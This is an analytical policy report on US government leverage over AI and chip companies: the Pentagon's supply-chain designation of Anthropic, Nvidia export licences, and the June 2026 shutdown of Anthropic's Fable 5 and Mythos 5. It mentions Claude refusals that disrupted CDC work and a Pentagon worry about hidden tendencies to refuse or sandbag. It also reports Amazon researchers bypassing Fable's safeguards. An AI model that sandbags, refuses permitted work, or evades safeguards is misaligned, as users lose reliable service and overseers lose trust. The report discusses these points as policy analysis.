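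Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Using the same methods of interpretation and the law's history, she concluded that Congress had been concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a supply-chain risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

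The statutes' different wording explains part of the conflict between the two courts, since Anthropic is a "person" even if it is not an "adversary", but it doesn't explain why they reached opposite conclusions about motive. Lin focused on Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiations, while Katsas described the speech at issue as support for regulation. The courts also gave different weight to the same kind of evidence. Lin noted that one set of refusals had affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation came from an Anthropic executive's question to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to that use.

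On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026) expects the court to grant it in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under the 2018 statute stands, although Lin set aside the other designation and ruled against the government-wide ban.

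The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the government's lawyers told the California court that the section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude on work for other customers. After the D.C. Circuit's decision, however, the Law360 legal analysis *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. A cautious company may go further than the law requires to avoid losing the Pentagon as a customer.

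### The case for the Pentagon

The government's strongest argument is that elected officials should decide how the military fights. Voters elect the president and Congress, and Congress can forbid a weapon or a kind of surveillance. A supplier that prohibits a lawful use is setting a limit that elected officials chose not to set. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). If every AI company had its own list of forbidden uses, officers would have to know what each company allowed before relying on its model.

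A restriction could also get in the way during an emergency. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. An officer responding to an attack may not have time for that call. Lin described the call as part of Anthropic's offer to permit exceptions, but even a well-meant offer would have left the company with the final say.

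The Pentagon also has to trust software it cannot fully inspect. Anthropic trains each model to follow principles the company wrote, and tests might miss a hidden tendency to refuse or do a task badly. Officials do not have to wait for sabotage before acting on that risk. Ending Anthropic's contract would not have removed the risk, because contractors such as Palantir had built Claude into their products. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that courts should give more weight to the uncertainty a vital supplier creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses".

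These arguments support the Pentagon's right to stop buying Claude and keep it out of military systems, but they do much less to justify the rest of what Trump and Hegseth announced. Ending a housing finance agency's use of Claude doesn't make soldiers safer, and Hegseth's lawyers did not defend his order that contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic.

### The case against the designation

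Anthropic's supporters argue that the government punished a company for a safety restriction. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because Claude might make mistakes, which is the kind of warning a buyer should want from a manufacturer. The Pentagon could have bought from someone else, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so.

Officials also did not act as if they feared sabotage. They planned to keep Claude for up to six months, and the military reportedly used it in operations in Iran at the time. From April 2026 the government worked with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency had begun using it, according to press reports cited by Lin. Trump's ban covered all Anthropic products without distinguishing between uses, though officials could reasonably reply that a model can be useful for finding software flaws and still be unsuitable for combat.

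Critics worry most about the effect on other companies. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without warning, and 38 employees of major AI companies said the government's actions would discourage open debate about the risks of AI. Tillipman writes that every other frontier developer had now seen the consequences of defying the government. Altman predicted that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be Elon Musk's xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want."

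This is evidence of fear, but it is harder to find a safeguard that a company dropped because of what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI kept its technical controls and strengthened its surveillance term after the designation, though it did so under pressure from the public and employees. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning may do more damage over time. The court used Anthropic's account of how it trains Claude as evidence of a risk, so other developers may now be less willing to tell military customers what their models will refuse to do, which would not make those customers safer.

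### The five questions

The table applies the report's five questions to the cybersecurity certification, the clauses on neutral AI and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

| Question | Cybersecurity certification | "Woke AI" clauses | "All lawful uses" and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the demand concern the hazard that the lever exists to control? | Yes, the theft of defense information | Partly; a buyer can ask for accuracy, but neutrality is hard to define | Disputed; the demand was a normal contract matter, but the penalty came from laws on supply-chain security |
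| Did the company promise something specific? | Yes, a named level of security | Only in general terms | Anthropic promised nothing; OpenAI accepted lawful uses, with limits tied to existing law |
| Did anyone outside the company check? | Yes, at the higher levels | The agency that buys the model judges compliance | No outsider can see how the military uses either company's models |
| Did the change outlast the threat? | Yes; the program has survived two changes of administration | Too early to tell | Anthropic did not change its position; the Pentagon's policy and the exclusion remain |
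| Did officials or their allies gain anything else? | Nothing apparent | A political goal of the president | A public example of a critic, according to Lin; no evidence of payment |

Whether the hazard was present in the Anthropic case depends on which power officials were using. A buyer has power over its own contracts so that it can get products it can use, and the Pentagon's demand fit that purpose. The power to exclude a supplier as a security risk is much more severe. If Lin and Henderson are right, Congress meant it for saboteurs and spies, and its connection to a dispute over contract terms is weak. If Katsas is right, the connection is strong, but the same reasoning could apply to almost any developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests.

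Officials wanted fewer restrictions, so their demand did not produce a safety concession from Anthropic. They would say that removing a vendor's limits protects soldiers from a tool that might refuse an order. Nobody has published a case in which either of the two disputed limits stopped a military operation.

Whether officials stood to gain in other ways is also disputed. In a memo to employees that The Information published, Amodei wrote that the administration disfavored Anthropic for not supporting Trump, for backing AI regulation and for keeping its limits on how its models are used. OpenAI gained business from Anthropic's exclusion, but no public evidence shows that officials acted to help OpenAI.

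BP's suspension from federal contracts ended after the company accepted conditions on drilling and oversight. Hegseth's letter gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal but did not specify any change that would end the exclusion. If Lin was right that accepting the contract term would not have been enough, Anthropic had no reliable way to get relief, and another developer in its position would have less reason to concede.

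## Export licences, tariffs and ownership stakes in the chip trade

In 2018 the US government gave the Chinese phone and telecommunications equipment maker ZTE clear conditions for relief, unlike Anthropic, but only after President Trump intervened during his trade negotiations with China. Within the same few weeks, officials used export controls both to enforce the law and to bargain.

### ZTE's ban and its reversal

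In March 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to illegally shipping American equipment to Iran, agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion and promised to discipline the staff involved. The Commerce Department later learned that ZTE had dismissed four senior employees but had let 35 others keep their full bonuses. In April 2018 the department barred American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years. ZTE depended on American chips and software, and within a month it had stopped its main operations.

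On May 13 Trump wrote that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE back into business, because "Too many jobs in China lost". A day later he called the case part of a larger trade deal, while his commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, was still describing it as an enforcement action separate from trade.

Under a new settlement in June, ZTE paid another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow, which it would lose if it broke the terms. It had to replace its board and senior managers and pay for a compliance team, chosen by the department, that would report to the department for ten years. The department lifted the ban in July but kept the power to restore it during those ten years.

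These terms, which run until 2028, improved on the 2017 settlement. They addressed the offence itself and put monitors inside a company that had misled the officials checking on it. But they were a retreat from the ban, which stopped the company from buying American chips and therefore from passing them to Iran.

The United States made no obvious gains in the trade talks. The first American tariffs on Chinese goods took effect a week before ZTE's ban ended. Later that month the chip designer Qualcomm gave up its purchase of the Dutch company NXP because Beijing had not approved it. The Senate passed a defense bill that would have restored the ban on ZTE, but Congress dropped that provision from the final law.

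### How a chip licence works

Since October 2022, a chip has needed a licence for sale to China if its computing power exceeds Commerce Department limits. The maker applies to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, naming the chip, quantity, buyer and intended use. The State, Defense and Energy departments can review the application and object. Depending on the rules, officials may apply a presumption of denial, refusing unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to, or review the application case by case, with no default outcome. An exporter that breaks the licence conditions risks fines, prosecution or a ban like ZTE's.

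Officials designed the controls to keep China from getting the computing power it would need for advanced weapons, surveillance and frontier AI models. The number of chips matters as well as their quality, because a developer can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay under US export limits. In April 2025 the Commerce Department sent the company an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence, with immediate effect. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and supply orders it could no longer use. In July, officials told the company they would grant licences, and in August they added the condition that the government receive 15 percent of the revenue. The same terms applied to AMD's comparable chip, the MI308.

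### The 15 and 25 percent shares

The August arrangement was barely formalized in law. Nvidia told investors that officials expected the government to receive 15 percent or more of the revenue from licensed sales, but that the government had not published a regulation requiring it.

The terms for the H200 were more formal. Trump announced them on social media in December 2025, and in January 2026 the department published a rule that replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. An applicant must show that its sales will not cause shortages for American buyers, screen its customers, and ship China no more than half the volume it sells in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also verify the chips' performance.

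The laboratory test also gave the government a way to collect its share. Taiwanese factories make the H200, so chips that stop in the United States for testing on their way to China count as imports, and a separate order put a 25 percent tariff on them. Congress forbids fees on export licences but lets the president impose tariffs for national security. According to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026), Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia when it made both deals, told lawmakers in December 2026 that the payment was a licensing fee for inspecting the technology, which doesn't help the government's case that it is only a tariff.

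| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | August 2025 | December 2025 |
| Government's share | 15 percent | 25 percent |
| Legal form | An expectation that officials attached to licences, with no published rule | A published export rule and a separate import tariff |
| Published security terms | None specific to the deal | US testing, a cap on volume, customer checks |
| Sales to China | About $50 million in the quarter after the deal | Very few by July 2026, then $2.4 billion of licensed sales in one quarter, then a halt |

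The H20 deal raised little money because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. A 15 percent share of $50 million in sales is only $7.5 million. Beijing also restricted the H200. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that most of each Chinese buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia wrote down $400 million of unsold H200s in the quarter it reported that month.

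Sales then rose sharply. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation data center chips to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The government's share would be about $600 million if it collected 25 percent on all of these sales. Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China by November 17, when it announced the sales figure.

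### What happened to the security rationale

Huang testified under oath to two House committees on December 1, 2026, about how he and Trump had settled on the H200 fee. "President Trump started at 50 percent," he said (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Huang suggested 15 percent, and Trump decided on 25. Nothing in this account concerns what China could do with the chips. Huang also said that Nvidia would comply if the government asked for the same fee on Blackwell, a newer and much more powerful line that it is not allowed to sell to China.

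Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected to the 15 percent deal in 2025. "We shouldn't be gambling with our national security to raise revenue," he said. His argument is strong, because if a chip is too dangerous to sell to a Chinese military supplier, a higher price doesn't make the sale safe.

The administration defended the sales on security grounds. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued that selling China older chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology and take business from Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer. On this view, the sales serve national security and the payment is a bonus for taxpayers. The January rule also contains terms that address the hazard, and an outsider with access to the records could check the cap on volume and the laboratory results.

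The licensing records offer some evidence of how strictly officials applied the rule. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export statute to publish these normally confidential records. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to send China 3.4 million AI chips, and the department approved about 879,000, or roughly a quarter, including nearly 580,000 H200s. Some of the other requests may still have been pending.

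The buyers are more troubling, because they include four companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies: Tencent (150,000 chips), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and BYD (4,000). In AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, the former US official Chris McGuire said this called into question whether the department had done any serious security review. But Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that the Pentagon added some approved buyers to its list only after their licences had cleared. The department said its rule imposes significant additional security requirements, and Nvidia said its licences came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

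The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts to supply Chinese customers. In any case, Nvidia could not be relied on to judge the military risk of its own sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by its Republican majority, reports that Huang repeatedly said he was unfamiliar with military uses of his chips and would defer to the government. Deferring is reasonable for a company, provided that the officials are judging the risk and not the revenue.

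Officials tightened the rules even after putting a price on the licence. On November 16, 2026, the department issued a rule to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips in data centers abroad. It also required new licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saw a higher risk of smuggling. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the new licences, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The department relied on the 2018 export statute to impose the changes without asking for comments first.

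The new rule came amid a scandal over Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. Political pressure may therefore have influenced the rule more than any change in the assessment of risk. The November and January rules are also somewhat inconsistent, since a company such as Tencent can still apply for its own H200s while the department tries to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in Malaysia. The reason may be that many of the chips abroad are newer and more powerful than the H200. Mast and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, want Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of the year.

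At a Senate hearing on December 3, Senator Chris Van Hollen said that Nvidia had donated $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom (Decoding Fox News, 2026, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*). He also asked Huang about a fundraising dinner at Trump's Florida club that reportedly cost $1 million a plate. No public evidence connects the donation or the dinner to a licence. If Van Hollen meant the dinner that the press covered in April 2025, it did Nvidia little good at the time, because the government restricted the H20 within days.

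### Chips for the Emirates and the stake in World Liberty Financial

The most serious allegation of private gain concerns the United Arab Emirates. In May 2025 Trump agreed on a plan to let the country buy advanced American chips, reportedly up to 500,000 a year. In November the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's top chips to G42, an AI company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser.

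In early 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, from documents and people familiar with the deal, that investors backed by Tahnoon had agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company in which the Trump family holds a major stake. Eric Trump signed the agreement four days before his father's inauguration, and $187 million of the first payment went to entities belonging to the family. An Emirati fund that Tahnoon also chairs invested $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Two weeks before the chip agreement, a World Liberty co-founder announced that the fund would pay for this investment with World Liberty's digital dollar.

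IANS's *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats allege the Emirates received a series of favourable decisions after investing. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) reports that the investment also faces claims under the Constitution's ban on officials accepting payments from foreign states without the consent of Congress.

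World Liberty has confirmed that it sold the stake but denies any connection to chips. It says that neither Trump nor his envoy Steve Witkoff, whose family also has an interest in the company, took part in the sale. The White House says that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust. Basis Desk's *Trump Defends World Liberty Financial Stake, Denies Role* (2026), an AI-written news item and so a weak source, reports that Trump said in November that he knew "nothing" about the company.

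The payment and the approvals are both established, as is Tahnoon's interest in each, but nobody has published evidence that one was a condition of the other. A *New York Times* investigation in September 2025 examined the digital dollar transaction and the chip agreement and found no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one for the other.

The approvals also have other explanations. The administration wanted American chips to be the standard in the Gulf, and on the same day it approved the same number of chips for Humain, a Saudi company with no known stake in World Liberty. That comparison helps Trump's case but is not conclusive, because his family has business ties in Saudi Arabia too.

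The conflict of interest exists even if there was no bargain. The president's family had received a large sum from a man whose company needed a decision from the administration, and the public did not know this when officials made the decision.

The Emirati case also includes one of the better examples of export licences producing a security concession. American officials had long worried that G42's links to Huawei would give China access to American technology. In 2024, as G42 sought chips and a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft, the Biden administration got G42 to remove Chinese equipment from its systems and sell its Chinese investments. The November 2025 approvals also came with security and reporting requirements, but the department has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge how well those requirements work.

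In the 2025 plan, the Emirates also promised to build or finance American data centers at least as large as those they built at home. The investment may help the American economy, but it does not make chips in Abu Dhabi harder to smuggle.

### Chip tariffs and exemptions for investors

Unlike an export licence, a tariff applies to what a company imports. Officials can offer relief from it. The legal basis for chip tariffs is section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security.

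In August 2025 Trump announced a 100 percent tariff on chips and said he would spare companies building in the United States. He made the announcement beside Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, who had just raised the company's promised American investment by $100 billion to $600 billion. The tariff he imposed in January 2026 was much narrower. It was the 25 percent charge on advanced AI chips through which the government also collects its share of H200 sales, and it exempted chips for American data centers, among other uses. Trump said that broader tariffs might follow.

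An agreement with Taiwan that month set a formula for the promised relief. A Taiwanese company building a chip factory in the United States may import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity free of section 232 tariffs during construction, and up to 1.5 times its capacity once the factory is finished. Taiwanese companies also promised $250 billion of investment.

These exemptions have a strong nexus. A war or blockade around Taiwan could cut off most of the world's advanced chips, and a factory in Arizona reduces that danger. Officials can also check whether the factories have been built. The Taiwanese formula is easier to check than Apple's arrangement, because any company can calculate its allowance without asking the president. Apple's $600 billion included spending it had already planned, so it is hard to know how much the threat added. The formula also leaves officials less room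 for the favouritism that Fotak and colleagues found in the earlier exemptions from tariffs on China.

None of this concerns the safety of AI models. In return for exempting a data center's chips from a 25 percent tariff, officials could have asked its owner to meet a security standard for model weights, much as Biden's lease terms did. Such a condition would have fit fairly naturally in a national security law, but the published exemptions do not include it.

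### Tariff threats against foreign rules

The administration has also used the threat of tariffs against other countries' regulation of American technology companies. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and rules. In August he threatened any country that kept such measures with additional tariffs and limits on its access to American chips. He says these laws single out American companies. That complaint has some basis, since most of the companies covered by the EU's Digital Markets Act are American, though the EU replies that the law applies to any company of sufficient size.

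The threats have worked at least once. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. But the effect of such threats on safety rules is much harder to establish.

The closest example of a lost safety requirement comes from Britain. In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed an AI bill, partly to align with the Trump administration. The bill was expected to require developers to give their most powerful models to the government's AI Security Institute for testing. Ministers also feared that regulation would drive companies away, so they might have delayed the bill even without American pressure.

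The EU has softened its AI Act, which places duties on companies according to the risk of their systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a delay. The *Financial Times* had reported that the Commission was discussing changes to the act with the Trump administration. Five days after the Commission's proposal, Lutnick told European ministers in Brussels that they could have lower steel and aluminium tariffs if they reconsidered their digital rules. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, called this "blackmail".

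European politicians and companies had their own reasons for the delay. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had criticized the act's burden in a 2024 report on European competitiveness, before Trump's election. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late. American pressure probably made a delay easier to justify, but nobody has shown that the EU would have kept to its timetable without it.

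The parts of the act that matter most for frontier models have so far survived. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Commission went ahead with these duties, and with a code of practice explaining how to meet them, although the US government had objected to the code.

### Government ownership

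A shareholding is the most lasting form of leverage, because it doesn't end when a licence expires or a tariff changes. The government's 2025 stake in Intel began with Trump's demand on August 7 that the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in China. Two weeks later Intel agreed to give the government 9.9 percent of its shares in return for CHIPS Act money, most of which Congress had meant as grants for building factories.

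Documents from a shareholder lawsuit suggest that Intel had little choice. According to materials prepared for Intel's board and quoted in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026), a Commerce Department lawyer warned the company's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The finance chief also heard that "rejection will have consequences", and that the board should consider the value of a friend in the administration, who could help with customers. The full notes of the meetings remain under seal at Intel's request.

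The administration argued that taxpayers should share in the gains from a company they were rescuing, and Intel's share price has since risen. But in exchange for shares, the government dropped most of the conditions on Intel's earlier grants, including milestones for building factories and a right to recover the money if Intel missed them. Those conditions served the purpose of the CHIPS Act. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so it gained little formal influence over how the company is run.

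In 2026 officials discussed extending this approach to AI developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly favored putting AI shares into Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a national investment fund. *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the talks took place before the June export order against Anthropic and had produced no decision. Microsoft and Meta showed little interest, but OpenAI had pitched a version of the idea a year earlier. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a law that would give the public direct stakes in the largest AI companies.

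Sharing the profits of AI with the public is a serious aim, and the ordinary tax system may not achieve it. But a government that owns shares in an AI company also has to decide when that company's product is too dangerous to sell. If it owned 10 percent of a developer worth $900 billion, and holding back a risky model reduced the company's value by 5 percent, the government's shares would lose $4.5 billion. Officials might still do the right thing, but they would have a financial reason not to.

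Taxing corporate profits already gives the government a milder version of this problem. Owning shares makes it worse by tying the government to particular companies. A government that owned part of one developer and none of its rival would gain by treating the rival more strictly. Officials would also know about an order before other investors did. And a president can point to a share price as a personal success, as Trump regularly does with Intel's.

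Some evidence suggests that regulators are more lenient with government-owned facilities. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private facilities under American environmental laws. Publicly owned power plants and hospitals broke clean air rules more often than private ones, and regulators were less likely to fine them. A federal minority stake in a chipmaker may have weaker effects, since those facilities belong wholly to governments, often local ones.

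Nvidia may be the next company in which the government takes a stake. Trump told the *New York Post* in early December that he had thought about taking one, and officials told Semafor that the idea was serious, although he had not yet raised it with Nvidia. Huang told the House committees that the Chinese market Nvidia has left is worth about $100 billion a year. If Trump took the stake and then let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China on the terms Huang said he would accept, the government would profit from each sale through both the tariff and its shares, while the Commerce Department would still decide whether the sales were safe.

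## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models and the review system that followed

The Commerce Department's export powers cover software and technical knowledge as well as chips. On June 12, 2026, the department applied them to two of Anthropic's models, the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The department withdrew the controls 18 days later. By then officials had also asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, and critics were calling the result a licensing system.

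### Testing by agreement

Before 2026, government testing of new models depended mainly on developers' consent. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI, access to major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public disclosure of the tests and did not cover some frontier developers. CAISI could warn a company about a model but had no legal power to stop its release.

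Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, made this arrangement look inadequate. The model could find unknown flaws in software, including programs that experts had examined for decades, and combine several of them into a working attack without human help. Kahn (2026) reports in *'Fix this code'* that a Mythos model was the first to complete both test ranges that Britain's AI Security Institute uses to measure hacking ability.

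Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 12 American technology and financial companies so they could fix flaws in their own systems before hackers found them, and then to about 40 more. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the growing list led national security officials to lose trust in Anthropic. The administration approved another 111 organizations, many of them abroad, but Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telephone company, had ties to China. Press reports identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for the suspicion.

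The White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls over the Korean company's access, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic ended that access without being threatened. If the White House is right, officials had already used the threat of export controls once by early June, for something close to the controls' ordinary purpose.

### Executive Order 14409

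President Trump signed the order on June 2. The Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to build a two-part review system.

The first part was a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattacks and cyberdefense. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would set the threshold at which a model became a "covered frontier model". Officials would share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not learn how close its model was to the threshold.

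The second was a voluntary framework. A developer could ask whether its model met the threshold and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Officials and the developer would choose those partners together. The public could wait longer than a month, because the 30 days cover only the time before the partners get the model.

The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing protects developers less than it seems to. Another clause preserves every power agencies already have under other laws, and a third gives no one the right to enforce the order in court. The Commerce Department could therefore use its export powers against a model ten days later without violating the order's text.

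The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a voluntary system leaves gaps if a major developer stays out, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the danger. The June 12 order made it much less likely that a major developer would stay out.

### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Anthropic had trained it to refuse dangerous hacking requests and put classifiers in front of it. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Officials had warned Anthropic that they would use the launch to try out the new executive order, according to sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. But the framework was not due until August 1, so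 Anthropic had no finished procedure to follow. Anthropic says it had explicit government approval to release Fable.

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and hosts its models, so it had good reason to test Fable's safeguards. Its researchers found a way around them and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with the White House about something else. Officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger it posed to banks. Jassy did so the same day and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' frontier models.

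The NSA reviewed Amazon's findings and the administration judged the evidence sufficient, according to the Korean outlet Digital Today. The NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also reports a fear that Chinese developers would copy the model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions.

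Anthropic and the administration give different accounts of June 12. In *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Axios cites a source at Anthropic who said officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. Administration officials say they spent hours trying to persuade the company. Over several calls, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow and not a serious danger, and Bessent told him, "You're making the wrong decision."

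David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote afterwards that Amodei had refused either to fix the flaw or to withdraw the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Sources close to Anthropic say it never refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company that calls a flaw minor can sound as if it is refusing to act. One official told Fox Business that the company had said Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat, but a source close to Anthropic denied there was any retreat.

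The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it had shut off both models by about 10 p.m.

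### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, the same kind the department had sent Nvidia about the H20. The other departments that review licence applications do not have to approve these letters. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that this one had not gone through interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026).

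Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One regulates exports that could help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick's order covered nearly all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries, and identified no military intelligence use. The other provision lets officials put temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

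Even if the models are controlled technology, the department has to show that letting someone use them is an export. The rule on showing controlled technology to foreign nationals applies only if the company has released the technology to them. Giving a foreign employee a model's weights would probably count as a release, but an ordinary user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. The department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

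The department could reply that distillation lets a foreign user extract the technology through the model's answers. The law review responds that under the department's rules for ordinary software, sharing a finished program does not count as releasing its source code, even though a skilled person can, with a lot of work, reconstruct the code from the program.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the department's authority plausible, partly on a different theory: an answer containing the information needed to make or use a cyberweapon could itself be controlled technology. This theory would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology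 remotely, which it would have had less reason to do if the law already covered them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, arguing in part that a law protecting the free flow of information covers the models' output. The department dropped the controls a week later, which probably left a judge with little to decide. Anthropic did not sue. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Hendrix (2026) in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* that he thought Anthropic did not want another legal fight just before going public.

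### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's senior technical staff went to Washington that weekend, and talks began at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15, but soon stalled. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. A source familiar with the administration's thinking described a softer condition to Axios, that Anthropic change its attitude so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy", but engineers could not test whether either demand had been met.

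Stamos contrasted this with the grounding of an aircraft. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounds a Boeing plane, he said, Boeing knows why and knows what it must do to fly again. This somewhat overstates how clear the FAA's requirements are, since the agency also relied on judgment when it lifted Boeing's production cap. But Boeing at least had six measures to work on, while Anthropic had no written standard.

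The two sides agreed on a fix for the known flaw and a set of promises. The government lifted the controls in stages, through two more letters from Lutnick.

| Letter | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | What Lutnick kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Licence needed for foreign nationals everywhere | Licence needed for foreign nationals everywhere | Control "until further notice" |
| June 26 | No change | No licence for listed American companies and agencies, their foreign staff or Anthropic's foreign staff | The right to change the terms, or the list, at any time |
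| June 30 | No licence | No licence | The right to reimpose the controls |

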